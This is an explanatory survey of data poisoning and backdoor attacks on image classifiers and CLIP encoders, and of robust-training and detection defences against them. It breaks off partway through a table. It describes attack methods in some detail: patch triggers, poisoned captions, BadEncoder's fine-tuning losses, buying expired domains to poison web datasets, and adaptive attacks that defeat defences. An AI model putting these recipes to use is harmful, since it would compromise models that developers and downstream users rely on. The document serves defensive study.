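# Robust training and backdoor detection as defences against data poisoning

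## What are poisoning and backdoor attacks, and where can a defender act?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker adds or alters examples in a dataset so that a model trained on it misbehaves in a way the attacker has chosen. Developers of large image models gather much of their data from the open web without human review, which gives outsiders a real chance of getting poisoned examples into it. In a closely related attack, the attacker tampers with a finished model, rather than its training data, and then offers the model for download.

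Defences fall broadly into two groups. Robust training changes how a model learns, to try to stop it from learning the planted behaviour. Detection means looking for the attack in the data or in the finished model.

### Poisoning, triggers and backdoors

In the crudest attack on an image classifier, the attacker mislabels so many training photographs that the classifier becomes less accurate across all classes. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this availability poisoning and notes that ordinary performance figures usually reveal it.

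Targeted poisoning is much narrower. The attacker picks one photograph, say of a dog, and poisons the data so that the trained classifier labels that photograph a banana. The classifier still labels other images normally, and the attacker does not have to alter the dog photograph at test time.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker chooses a trigger, such as a small checkerboard patch, and manipulates the training so that the classifier labels any photograph with the patch in its corner as "banana". The classifier behaves normally on photographs without the patch, so the attacker can choose which images it misclassifies by adding the patch to them.

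Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the patch backdoor in *BadNets*. They built a street-sign classifier that read stop signs as speed-limit signs when the stop sign carried a sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. Accuracy on unmarked signs fell by less than 1%. They explained that normal testing misses the backdoor because a customer accepts a new model if it is accurate enough on held-out photographs, and none of those photographs contains the trigger. The attacker does not need to know which photographs the customer will use.

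Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered just enough to fool a model that was trained without tampering. Unlike an adversarial example, which exploits a weakness the model already had, a backdoor attack relies on a weakness that an attacker put there.

Triggers have become harder to spot since 2017. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes patterns blended faintly into the whole picture, slight geometric warps, and everyday objects such as glasses. Some attackers also leave the labels correct ("clean-label" poisoning), so a person checking the data finds nothing mislabelled. According to NIST, however, most defences were developed for image classifiers and fixed trigger patterns.

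### Two measurements

Researchers judge attacks and defences mainly by clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model gets right. ASR is the share of triggered images on which the model does what the attacker wants.

Suppose a backdoored classifier is tested on 1,000 photographs, 50 of them of bananas. It labels 760 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 76%. To measure ASR, the tester sets the 50 bananas aside, stamps the patch on the other 950, and counts how many the classifier labels "banana". If it labels 912 that way, the ASR is 96%. An untampered classifier might mislabel 19 of the same patched images as bananas, and this 2% is the baseline that a perfect defence would reach. A defence that lowers the ASR to 4% and clean accuracy to 74.5% has removed most of the attack's effect while reducing clean accuracy by 1.5 percentage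 points.

Papers differ on which images they include when calculating ASR. *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) leaves out images that already belong to the target class, as in the example. Abbasi and colleagues' formula covers the whole test set, so real bananas count as successes too. The difference is negligible with 50 bananas in 1,000 images, but with ten classes of equal size, even a clean model would show an ASR of around 10%.

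### Encoders and contrastive pre-training

Many image systems start from an encoder, a model that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images with similar content get embeddings that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Other developers build downstream models on top of the encoder, for example by training a small classifier on its embeddings.

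Contrastive pre-training is a common way to make such an encoder. The best-known case is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder place their embeddings in the same space. Training pulls each image towards its own caption and away from the captions of other images.

In each step the training program takes a batch of B image-caption pairs and computes the similarity sᵢⱼ between every image i and every caption j. The image-to-text half of the loss, as Wang and colleagues write it out, is in slightly simplified notation:

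L(image→text) = −(1/B) Σᵢ log [ exp(τ·sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(τ·sᵢⱼ) ]

Here τ is a scaling factor that the model learns along with its other parameters. The fraction compares an image's similarity to its own caption with its similarity to all captions in the batch, including its own. When the image is much more similar to its own caption than to the others, the fraction is close to 1 and its negative logarithm is close to 0. The text-to-image half compares each caption with all the images in the batch, and the full loss is the average of the two halves.

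Suppose a batch holds three captions and τ is 10. If an image has similarity 0.3 to its own caption and 0.1 to each of the other two, the fraction is about 0.79 and the image contributes a loss of 0.24. Now suppose an attacker has paired a patched image of a dog with a banana caption. The image's similarity to that caption is only 0.1, while its similarity to another caption in the batch, about dogs, is 0.3. The fraction drops to 0.11 and the loss rises to 2.24. Training then changes the encoders to reduce this large loss, which makes the patched dog image more similar to the banana caption.

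After pre-training, CLIP can classify images without labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a banana", and CLIP predicts the class whose sentence is most similar to the image. Most tests of attacks on CLIP use zero-shot classification.

### Poisoning CLIP with a few captions

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, showed how little poisoned data it takes to attack such training. Their attacker first collects a set of captions for the target class. The simplest method is to search the training data for every caption that contains the class name. This works even though some captions fit badly, such as one about a basketball hoop when the target is "basketball". For targeted poisoning, the attacker pairs one chosen photograph with these captions and adds the pairs to the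 dataset. For a backdoor, the attacker stamps the same patch on many different photographs and pairs them with the captions.

The attacker varies the captions so that training moves the image's embedding instead of the captions'. When an image and its caption do not match, training can bring their embeddings together by moving either one. If the poison used only one caption, the text encoder might learn an odd meaning for it. With many different banana captions, moving all their embeddings is harder than moving the poisoned image's. In the backdoor version, the photographs vary as well, so the patch is the only visual feature that all the poisoned images share.

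The experiments used Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3 million pairs, and an open-source copy of CLIP. The success rate for targeted poisoning was the share of 32 trained models that misclassified the chosen photograph. Three poisoned pairs, or 0.0001% of the data, succeeded 40% of the time in making a zero-shot classifier pick the attacker's label out of 1,000. On a dataset five times larger, 15 pairs succeeded 20% of the time. The backdoor needed more poisoned data, reaching an ASR of about 50% with 300 pairs, or 0.01%. Earlier clean-label backdoors on ordinary classifiers had needed about 1% of the training data. None of the poisoned models lost a statistically significant amount of zero-shot accuracy.

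The embeddings of two unrelated natural images typically have a similarity of about 0.1, but those of two images with the trigger had a similarity of 0.78, whatever else the images showed.

In 2021, it was an open question whether an outsider could place 300 pairs in a dataset, or 40,000 in one the size of CLIP's. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) answered much of this question. Large image datasets are often just lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some addresses are on expired domains, and anyone who buys such a domain can replace its images for everyone who downloads them later. For either of two popular datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, 60 dollars would have bought control of 0.01% of the images. This attacker cannot change the captions, as Carlini and Terzis assumed an attacker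 could, but can choose domains whose images already have suitable captions. Six of the ten datasets in the study have since adopted integrity checks that detect swapped images.

According to a 2023 paper, there were no known real attacks on web-scale datasets. The documented cases that NIST lists instead involve systems that kept learning from their users, such as Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016 and Gmail's spam filter.

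### Planting a backdoor in a finished encoder

An attacker who has the encoder itself does not need poisoned captions. In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) fine-tune a copy, f′, of a clean encoder f until the copy contains the backdoor. The attacker may be the company that made the encoder, or a third party who downloads a clean one, alters it and republishes it.

The ingredients are modest. The attacker needs a trigger, a collection of unlabelled images (the "shadow dataset") and at least one ordinary photograph of the target class (the "reference input"). For the running example, the reference input is a picture of a banana. Fine-tuning then minimises a sum of three terms, L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂, where the two λ's are weights that the authors normally set to 1. Each term is a negative similarity, so a lower value means that two embeddings have become more alike:

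- L₀ compares patched shadow images with the banana picture, both under f′. Lowering it moves everything with a patch to where the banana is.
- L₁ compares the banana picture under f′ with the same picture under f. It keeps the banana where a downstream classifier will recognise it as a banana.
- L₂ compares unpatched shadow images under f′ and f. It keeps ordinary behaviour the same.

L₀, L₁ and L₂ were all necessary. In a test with a small encoder and the target class "truck", the full attack reached an ASR of 99.73%. The ASR fell to 9.48% without L₀, 59.15% without L₁ and 9.09% without L₂. Removing L₂ also damaged the encoder, reducing accuracy from about 76% to 50%. The choice of reference picture mattered too. Two other truck photographs, neither of which the downstream classifier recognised as a truck, gave ASRs of only 11.64% and 0.23%. Using all three photographs together brought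 the ASR back to 99.24%, so an attacker can easily guard against a bad choice by using several.

The attack also worked on OpenAI's released CLIP model, with 50,000 small images from a public dataset used in place of CLIP's private training data. On STL10, a ten-class image test, zero-shot accuracy fell from 94.60% to 92.80%, and the model classified 99.96% of triggered images as trucks. Clean CLIP classified 10.08% of them as trucks, probably because about a tenth of the test images really are trucks. The 99.96% rate is far higher than the 50% from poisoned captions, as expected when the attacker controls the training objective and changes the weights directly. Downstream classifiers inherit the backdoor from the encoder without the attacker modifying them.

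Later attacks on encoders also optimise the trigger. Wang and colleagues test several, including BadCLIP, whose trigger is a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, and BadVision, whose trigger is an imperceptible perturbation of the whole image.

### Where a defender can act

What a defender can do depends first of all on whether the defender trains the model.

A developer who trains on untrusted data holds the whole dataset, including the poison, and controls every step of training. The attacker's influence is also limited. *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023), which introduced the robust training method SafeCLIP, assumes that the attacker supplies at most 0.05% of the data for targeted poisoning and 0.15% for a backdoor. Attacks already work at rates well below these limits, but the defender still has mostly clean data to learn from.

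A developer who receives a finished encoder is in a much weaker position. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Platonic Defense* that downstream users typically cannot see the pre-training data or the training procedure. The attacker may have poisoned any fraction of the data, changed the weights, or both. If the attacker used the method of Jia and colleagues, there may be no poisoned dataset to find. Defences for this situation work with the model and whatever clean examples the user can obtain. Wang and colleagues, for instance, assume the defender has a small set of clean image-caption pairs but does not know the trigger or the target class.

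In one case from Gu and colleagues, a customer sends clean data to an outside company for training. This customer belongs with the second developer, because clean data does not help much if the company can return any weights it likes.

The defences line up along the life of a model as follows.

| Moment | Defence | What the defender must have |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Sample detection: find poisoned examples and remove them | The training data |
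| During training | Robust training: learn from the data without learning the attack | The data and control of training |
| After training | Model detection: decide whether the model has a backdoor | The finished model |
| After a backdoor turns up | Remediation: discard, retrain or repair the model | The model, and for retraining also the data |
| In use | Sample detection: reject inputs that seem to carry a trigger | Access to incoming inputs |

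Only the developer who trains the encoder can use the defences in the first two rows. Anyone with the finished encoder can attempt model detection, often through trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search for a small pattern that behaves like a trigger.

The survey *Safety at Scale* (2025), which covers 574 technical papers on the safety of large models, sorts defences for image-text models into robust training and backdoor detection. It limits robust training to attacks that work through poisoned data, and splits detection into trigger inversion, sample detection and model detection. The division is useful, but the survey counts CleanCLIP as robust training even though it fine-tunes a model that has already been poisoned. Wang and colleagues treat CleanCLIP as a repair, which fits better because someone who receives a compromised encoder can use it but cannot use SafeCLIP.

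*Safety at Scale* has no separate heading for backdoor removal, but it says that detection methods often need further mitigation to remove a backdoor completely. For example, DECREE, the survey's example of model detection for image-text encoders, can identify a compromised encoder but does not repair it.

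## How can a model be trained on poisoned data without learning the attack?

Robust training can work only if poisoned examples differ from clean ones in a way that shows up during training. Each method below exploits one such difference, and attackers have found ways to remove several of these differences.

Researchers first developed these methods for supervised learning, in which every training image has a class label. Defences for CLIP followed in 2023 and reuse some of the same ideas.

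### Anti-Backdoor Learning

A model usually learns a trigger faster than it learns to recognise objects. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, with each of nine attacks separately. The loss on the poisoned images always fell much faster than the loss on the clean ones, and for six of the attacks it was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the data). A trigger such as a patch is easier to learn because it looks the same in every image and comes with the same label, whereas dogs vary so much between photographs that a model needs many examples to recognise them.

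Li and colleagues found that stopping after a few epochs and deleting the images with the lowest loss is unreliable. Some poisoned images keep a high loss even though the average falls, and certain attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. If the developer waits longer, many clean images have a low loss too.

Their method, Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), therefore begins by widening the gap. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, the developer replaces the ordinary loss ℓ on each image with

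L = sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

where γ is a threshold, normally 0.5. A loss of 0.5 means that the model gives the labelled class a probability of about 61%. If the loss on a clean dog photograph is 0.8, the sign is positive and training lowers the loss as usual. Once it drops to 0.4, the sign turns negative and the next training step pushes it back up. Clean images therefore hover around the threshold, while the model learns the patched images so quickly that their loss falls well below it. After epoch 20, the developer isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss.

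For the remaining 80 epochs the loss is a difference:

L = (average ℓ over the other 99%) − (average ℓ over the isolated 1%)

Minimising this lowers the loss on most images but raises it on the isolated ones, which is called gradient ascent. To raise the loss on a patched dog labelled "banana", the model has to stop predicting "banana" when the patch is present. The isolated 1% is 500 images, and the attacker has poisoned 5,000, so at least 4,500 poisoned images stay in the main group. The method still works because all the poisoned images share one trigger and one target class, so breaking the link between trigger and class on a few hundred images also breaks it for the rest.

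Against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL cut the average ASR from 97.73% to 7.69% and raised average clean accuracy from 83.55% to 84.76%. The ASR fell to 3.04% for a simple patch, but only to 16.23% for a trigger blended faintly into the whole picture and 29.81% for the most resistant attack. Li and colleagues suspect that blended triggers are harder to isolate because they resemble patterns in ordinary photographs. Isolating more images lowers the ASR further, but the model then unlearns more clean images and loses accuracy.

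*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (August 2026) uses a related approach in which a decoy branch absorbs the backdoor during training. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate stays at 100% on the decoy branch and falls to 0% on the main branch.

### Decoupled training

A second approach for classifiers first trains most of the network without labels. In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) found that patched images formed their own cluster after ordinary supervised training, regardless of what they showed, but that patched images of dogs clustered with other images of dogs when the network was trained without labels. This suggests that the backdoor forms because the network learns its features and its labels together.

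Their defence has three stages:

1. The developer removes all labels and trains the main part of the network, the backbone, by contrastive learning on images alone. The training program makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and pulls their embeddings together while pushing different images apart. No label connects the patch to bananas, and the alterations often damage the patch.
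2. The developer freezes the backbone and trains only the last layers, using all the labels. A patched dog labelled "banana" now looks like a dog with a wrong label. The last layers cannot easily fit it, so its loss stays high. The half of the data with the lowest loss counts as credible.
3. The developer discards the labels of the other half and fine-tunes the whole network on both halves, with labels for the credible images only.

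ABL treats images with low loss as suspicious, whereas this method treats them as credible. Both can be right because ABL trains the whole network, which can then learn the patch, while the frozen backbone barely responds to it.

On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) of the patch attack fell from 100% to 0.96%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.92% to 92.41%. Training the backbone with labels returned the ASR to 100%, so most of the protection comes from training it without labels in the first stage. Stopping after the second stage gave an ASR of about 5% but an accuracy of only 82%, which the third stage raises by roughly ten points. The developer needs no trusted data, but the extra training takes time.

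### Attacks that break the assumptions

Both methods did well in their original tests. Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tested them and six others under less favourable conditions in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, and all eight failed against at least one type of attack.

ABL depends on the model learning the poisoned images before the clean ones, which does not happen if very few images are poisoned. An attacker can also add "cover samples", which are images that carry the trigger but have their correct label. For example, a photo of a dog with the trigger patch, labelled "dog", teaches the model to ignore the patch, which conflicts with the poisoned photos that label patched dogs "banana". The model then learns the backdoor more slowly, and the poisoned images can no longer be identified by their low loss.

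Decoupled training is instead vulnerable to triggers that a network can learn without labels. In one clean-label attack, the attacker adds a faint frequency pattern to images of the target class. The pattern survives cropping and recolouring, so the network can learn it as a feature of that class. The attack still succeeded more than 89% of the time against decoupled training.

Guo and colleagues' own method, PGRL, uses a small amount of trusted data: ten clean images per class, or 100 for CIFAR-10. The model first trains on these images alone for five epochs. Averaging their embeddings class by class gives a "prototype" for each class. Two checks then guide the rest of the training:

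- The program assigns every training image to a prototype, mainly by similarity, and also tries to spread the images evenly over the classes. It trains only on images whose assigned class matches their label. A patched dog near the dog prototype fails this check if its label is "banana".
- Each image that passes gets a weight between −1 and 1, depending on how close its features are to those of the clean images with the same label. A negative weight makes the model unlearn the image, much as in ABL.

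The checks compensate for each other's weaknesses. Cover samples delay the backdoor long enough for the label check to work. Without them, the model may learn the patch early and assign patched dogs to the banana prototype. The weights handle that case because these images still lie far from clean bananas.

The comparison also shows how well each method detects poisoned images. The first figure in each table cell is the share of poisoned images the method flagged, and the second is the share of clean images it flagged by mistake.

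| Method | Patch, 5% poison | Patch, 0.3% poison | Blended trigger with cover samples, 5% | Clean-label frequency pattern, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 95% / 1% | 2% / 5% | 0% / 5% | 93% / 1% |
| Decoupled training | 99% / 47% | 100% / 49% | 97% / 47% | 30% / 51% |
| PGRL | 99% / 2% | 100% / 3% | 96% / 3% | 93% / 3% |

Decoupled training always sets aside half of the data, so it flags about half of the clean images. PGRL kept the ASR below 2% and accuracy above 91% in all the main tests. On a set of 540,000 larger images, it cut the ASR from 97% to 1%, while accuracy fell from 67% to 66%.

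Guo and colleagues showed that an adaptive attack can still defeat PGRL if the attacker has full knowledge of it. They consider such knowledge a very strong assumption and argue that the successful trigger works more like an adversarial example than a backdoor. A developer who publishes the training recipe should probably take the result more seriously than Guo and colleagues do.

### Protecting contrastive learning on images

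The frequency attack is a bigger problem for developers who want an encoder rather than a classifier, because their training consists entirely of contrastive learning. *DIFT* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) studies this case. With 1% of the images poisoned and no defence, the frequency pattern reached an ASR of 99.0% on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, the contrastive method that decoupled training also uses.

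DIFT relies on the poisoned images' embeddings crowding together. After each epoch, the training program measures how far every embedding is from its k-th nearest neighbour and selects those with the smallest distances as candidates. Some clean images also sit in dense areas, so the program compares the candidates with ten trusted images per class. A clean candidate lies close to the trusted images of some class, while a poisoned one tends to be far from all of them. The program repeats the search until the set of suspects stops changing, then adds other images that closely resemble the suspects.

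Removing these images from the data is not enough, because the encoder has already learned some of the backdoor. The developer first fine-tunes it on the suspects alone, with a loss that pushes their embeddings apart:

L = −(average distance between two suspects) + λ · (average squared length of their embeddings)

The second term stops the embeddings from growing without limit. Training then continues on the remaining images, with the learning rate reset to its starting value.

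The ASR fell from 99.0% to 2.0%, and accuracy from 87.4% to 87.0%. Without the fine-tuning step, the model still assigned 86.4% of triggered images to the attacker's class. Zhu and colleagues explain that further training only slightly changes an encoder that already performs well on clean data, so the encoder stays near the backdoored solution. On a harder dataset with 100 classes, DIFT reduced the ASR from 49.1% to 5.3% but lowered accuracy by over four percentage points.

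Huang, Erfani and colleagues found in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) that CLIP's poisoned pairs lie in unusually sparse neighbourhoods, so a developer cannot apply the same density rule to CLIP unchanged.

### RoCLIP: matching images with other captions

The attack on CLIP pairs images with mismatched captions. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) observes that the representations of a poisoned image and its caption become similar only slowly at first. Thousands of dog photographs with dog captions all change the encoders in the same direction, and a dog photograph with a banana caption works against that change.

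This is the reverse of what ABL relies on, probably because the amounts of poison differed. Li and colleagues poisoned a tenth of their images. The backdoor in the main RoCLIP test consisted of 150 patched images in a million pairs, too few to dominate the early epochs. ABL also failed almost completely when only 0.3% of the data was poisoned, which fits this explanation.

RoCLIP uses the delay to break up the pairs. The training program keeps a pool of random captions, about 2% of the size of the dataset, and constantly replaces the oldest with new ones. In every third epoch, it matches each image with the most similar caption in the pool instead of its own. An ordinary dog photograph will usually get another caption about dogs. The patched dog photograph, whose own caption is about bananas, will probably get a dog caption too, or an unrelated one, so training does not link it to bananas.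 In the other epochs, the program uses the original pairs, because the pool often supplies poor matches early on. Throughout training, it also crops and recolours the images and varies the wording of the captions.

In a test of targeted poisoning on 16 photographs, a model trained with ordinary CLIP misclassified 15 as the attacker wanted (93.75%), while one trained with RoCLIP misclassified two (12.5%). RoCLIP also reduced the backdoor's success rate from 78% to 0%. Much of the protection against backdoors may come from altering the images and captions. In a smaller experiment, these alterations alone cut the backdoor's success rate from 42.3% to 0.33%. Targeted poisoning still succeeded 12.5% of the time, and adding the caption pool reduced that to 0%.

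RoCLIP also worked against far more poison than an attacker would normally need. With 1% of the data poisoned, targeted attacks succeeded every time without a defence and 12.5% of the time with RoCLIP. The researchers had to use the pool every second epoch instead of every third to achieve this, and the model became worse at some tasks.

The standard version reduced zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes from CLIP's 9.6% to 6.63%, so the original paper is generous in describing its accuracy as similar to CLIP's. (Both figures are low because the models trained on only a million pairs.) The stronger setting reduces accuracy more. *Better Safe than Sorry*, by the same three researchers, reports that with three million pairs it lowered zero-shot accuracy by 9.7 points on average over ten test sets.

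### SafeCLIP: sorting the pairs before training

That loss of accuracy led to SafeCLIP, which separates suspicious pairs from the rest instead of rematching every pair. The sorting has to happen before ordinary CLIP training, because with 0.01% of the data poisoned, a single epoch of that training made the poisoned pairs indistinguishable from clean ones by their similarity.

SafeCLIP begins with five epochs in which the image encoder learns from images alone and the text encoder from captions alone. This groups similar images together, such as pictures of dogs, and similar captions together, such as those about bananas. Images containing the attacker's patch might still cluster because they share it. To prevent this, SafeCLIP compares each image with its nearest neighbour from a pool of other images, and does the same for captions.

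At this point, nothing in the training has pulled dog images and dog captions together. One pass with the ordinary CLIP loss, at about a hundredth of the normal learning rate, connects them. This is enough training to link the large groups, but too little to link a few mismatched pairs.

Next the program computes how similar each image is to its caption and fits a mixture of two Gaussians, or bell curves, to the similarity scores. One curve describes well-matched pairs and the other poorly matched ones. The program then calculates the probability p that each pair belongs to the well-matched curve. Pairs with p above 0.9 form the safe set, and the rest form the risky set.

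To follow a poisoned pair through this step, take some invented numbers. Suppose the well-matched curve is centred on a similarity of 0.4 and the other on 0.1, both with a standard deviation of 0.1 and equal weight. The patched dog with the banana caption has a similarity of 0.05. The height of each curve at that point is proportional to exp(−d²/0.02), where d is the distance from the centre. For the well-matched curve this gives exp(−6.125), or 0.002, and for the other exp(−0.125), or 0.88. So p is 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.88), which is far below 0.9. Two clean pairs show how the rule treats ordinary data:

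| Pair | Similarity | p | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched dog, banana caption | 0.05 | under 0.01 | Risky |
| Dog, "a dog running on a beach" | 0.35 | 0.95 | Safe |
| Dog, "our best summer so far" | 0.20 | 0.18 | Risky |

The main training then applies a different loss to each set:

L = L(images alone and captions alone, on the risky set) + L(CLIP, on the safe set)

The model still trains on the patched dog image, but separately from its caption. Training pulls the image towards other dog images and the caption towards other banana captions, and no term in the loss compares the image with its caption. The image encoder can also still learn from the clean dog image with the vague caption.

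After each epoch, the program recalculates the similarities and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the data, so most clean pairs eventually enter it. Poisoned pairs should stay near the bottom of the ranking, and if one enters the safe set, the next recalculation can remove it.

On three million pairs, SafeCLIP reduced the success rate of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to 0% and that of the patch backdoor from 100% to 0%. Zero-shot accuracy was 0.9 points higher on average than with ordinary CLIP. With five warm-up epochs, training took about 30% longer. The separate losses on the risky set were necessary, because without them targeted poisoning succeeded 12.5% of the time on all three datasets tested.

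SafeCLIP is less effective at higher poisoning rates. With 0.1% of a million training pairs poisoned, one of the 16 targeted attacks succeeded. At 0.5%, the researchers could no longer separate most of the poisoned pairs from the clean ones after the warm-up, though they suggest that a small set of clean pairs would help. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025), which proposes a successor, reports that at this rate more than 70% of the clean data ends up in the risky set.

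Attackers have also started to target the captions. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) describes a text-based attack that kept a high success rate against both RoCLIP and SafeCLIP.

### Semantic Shield: checking parts of the image

RoCLIP and SafeCLIP evaluate an image as a whole. *Semantic Shield* (Ishmam and Thomas, 2024) instead checks which parts of the image match the caption. For a caption about a dog, a language model lists 25 features the picture might show, such as paws or fur, and the program keeps the five that best fit the image. A trigger patch matches none of them. It may cover a paw in one picture, but it will cover something else in the next.

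Training then changes the ordinary CLIP loss in three ways. It adds a term that aligns regions of the image with the listed features, and another that penalises the image encoder for giving weight to regions that match no feature, which reduces the influence of the patch. It also gives less weight in the CLIP loss to pairs in which few regions match.

Ishmam and Thomas measured the attack's success rate by how often the first caption the model retrieved for a triggered image belonged to the target class. With 0.01% of the data poisoned, this happened for 90.66% of images in the COCO dataset without a defence and 0.9% with Semantic Shield. Retrieval on ordinary images hardly changed. The researchers also adapted ABL to the same task, where it reduced the patch attack's success rate to 6.23% but had no effect on an attack whose trigger slightly warps the image. Semantic Shield reduced the warping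 attack's success rate to 0%.

It is less suited to charts or abstract captions, because the language model cannot list clear visual features for them. The researchers also leave open the possibility that an attacker could write captions that mislead the language model.

### Detection inside robust training

Most of these methods contain a detection step, so robust training and detection overlap. ABL isolates suspicious images, SafeCLIP sorts pairs into two sets, and DIFT is largely a detector with a repair step. Semantic Shield gives some pairs less weight rather than separating them. RoCLIP has no detection step and treats every pair alike.

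Robust training can work with a detector that would be too inaccurate for filtering alone. A developer who deletes suspicious examples and trains normally on the rest must catch nearly all the poison, because a few remaining poisoned pairs can be enough to attack CLIP. ABL, by contrast, can succeed after finding a tenth of the poisoned images. SafeCLIP can put most clean pairs in the risky set at first because it continues to learn from them.

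### Costs and limits

The strongest defence settings usually reduce accuracy. The stricter version of RoCLIP is the clearest example, but it also happens with ABL. With half of CIFAR-10 poisoned, ABL cut the ASR of the patch attack from 100% to 4.98%, but accuracy fell from 75.31% to 70.52%. With 70% poisoned, two of the four attacks tested still succeeded more than 60% of the time. Li and colleagues reasonably reply that nobody should train on such a dataset.

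Some methods also need much more computing time. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, ordinary training on CIFAR-10 took 3.8 hours, PGRL 4.4 hours and decoupled training 9.2 hours. The experiments on RoCLIP and SafeCLIP used at most three million pairs, less than a hundredth of CLIP's own training data, so it is uncertain how well their settings would work at that scale. None of these methods guarantees a clean model. Defences that offer guarantees generally combine the votes of many separately trained models.

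All of these methods require control of training, so they cannot help with a finished encoder. CleanCLIP, by contrast, is meant for finished encoders and needs clean pairs. Applying it to poisoned data during pre-training can increase the attack's success rate.

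## Can poisoned examples be found and the model retrained without them?

A developer who holds the training data can also try to find the poisoned examples, delete them and retrain. Unlike robust training, this doesn't change the training procedure, but the detector has to find nearly all of the poisoned examples. The developer also usually has to train twice, because most detectors need embeddings from a model already trained on the suspect data.

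### Two groups in one class

The first detectors of this kind, from 2018, were designed for labelled images. They rely on patched images forming a separate cluster in ordinary supervised training. Among the images labelled "banana", the network represents patched dogs differently from real bananas because it uses the patch to classify the dogs as bananas.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the direction in which the embeddings of a class vary most. A sizeable group of patched images pulls this direction towards itself. The outlier score of image i is

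τᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

where rᵢ is its embedding, r̄ is the average embedding of the class and v is the direction of greatest variation, which the program finds by singular value decomposition. The developer assumes an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, removes one and a half times that many from every class, and retrains from a random start.

One test on CIFAR-10 added 500 patched aeroplane images, labelled "bird", to the 5,000 real bird images. A network trained on this data classified 89.8% of patched aeroplanes as birds. The filter missed seven of the 500 poisoned images. After retraining without the images the filter removed, the network classified 1.5% of patched aeroplanes as birds, compared with 1.2% for a network trained only on clean data.

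The method depends on the poison being fairly common. Tran and colleagues prove that it separates poisoned from clean examples if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² limits the variance within each group and ε is the poisoned share of the class. With 10% poison the averages must be about 8σ apart to meet this condition, and with 0.1% about 77σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still work when the averages are closer.

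*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced activation clustering, which takes the last hidden layer's output for every image in each class, compresses it to a few dimensions and divides the class's images into two clusters. The algorithm always returns two clusters, so the developer still has to decide whether one is poisoned. A clean class tends to split into roughly equal halves, so a much smaller cluster is suspicious, as are two clusters unusually far apart. The developer can also retrain without one cluster and test the new network on the removed images. If it classifies images labelled "speed limit" as stop signs, they are probably poisoned.

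Neither method needs trusted data, but both need class labels. Researchers still use them where labels exist. For example, *SCRUB-FL* (2026) computes spectral signatures class by class in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own data.

### Without labels

An encoder's training data has no classes for activation clustering to split. Supplying labels afterwards does not solve the problem, as *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) showed for encoders that learn from images alone. Because there are no labels to falsify, the attacker puts the trigger on real images of the target class. If that class is bananas, for example, the poisoned images are bananas too, and they sit among ordinary images of bananas. Activation clustering did not pick out the target class even when it was given the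 true labels.

In *ASSET*, Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) adapted several older detectors to unlabelled data, and each found less than 26% of the poisoned examples on average. Their own method needs a small set of trusted images, but no labels for them. It trains a model to have both a low loss on the trusted images and a high loss on the whole training set. The two goals roughly cancel out for clean images, while poisoned images keep a high loss.

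Li, Pang and colleagues also tried deleting the densest clusters of embeddings, which relies on the same crowding as DIFT. They found that a few missed images can do a lot of damage. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned (500 images), one setting found 96.6% of the poison and reduced the ASR from 98.3% to 13.3%. That is close to no attack, since a one-pixel trigger too weak to work had an ASR of about 10% in the same study. A more cautious setting found 80.1% of the poison, missed about 100 images and left an ASR of 43.8%. With 5% poisoned, finding 97.8% of the poison still left an ASR of 59.8%.

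### Sparse neighbourhoods in CLIP

For CLIP, Huang and colleagues use the opposite sign, that poisoned pairs have sparse neighbourhoods. They first train CLIP normally on the untrusted data. They then draw random batches of 2,048 pairs and compare each image's embedding with all the other image and caption embeddings in its batch.

One of their scores is the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF), a standard tool for finding outliers:

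SLOFₖ(q) = (1/k) Σₒ [ k-dist(q) / k-dist(o) ]

Here q is the image being scored, k-dist(q) is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, and the sum runs over its k nearest neighbours o. The score compares how sparse the data is around an image with how sparse it is around its neighbours, and a value near 1 is normal.

The following invented example uses k = 3, although the researchers used 16.

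| Image | Its k-dist | Its neighbours' k-dists | Ratios | SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
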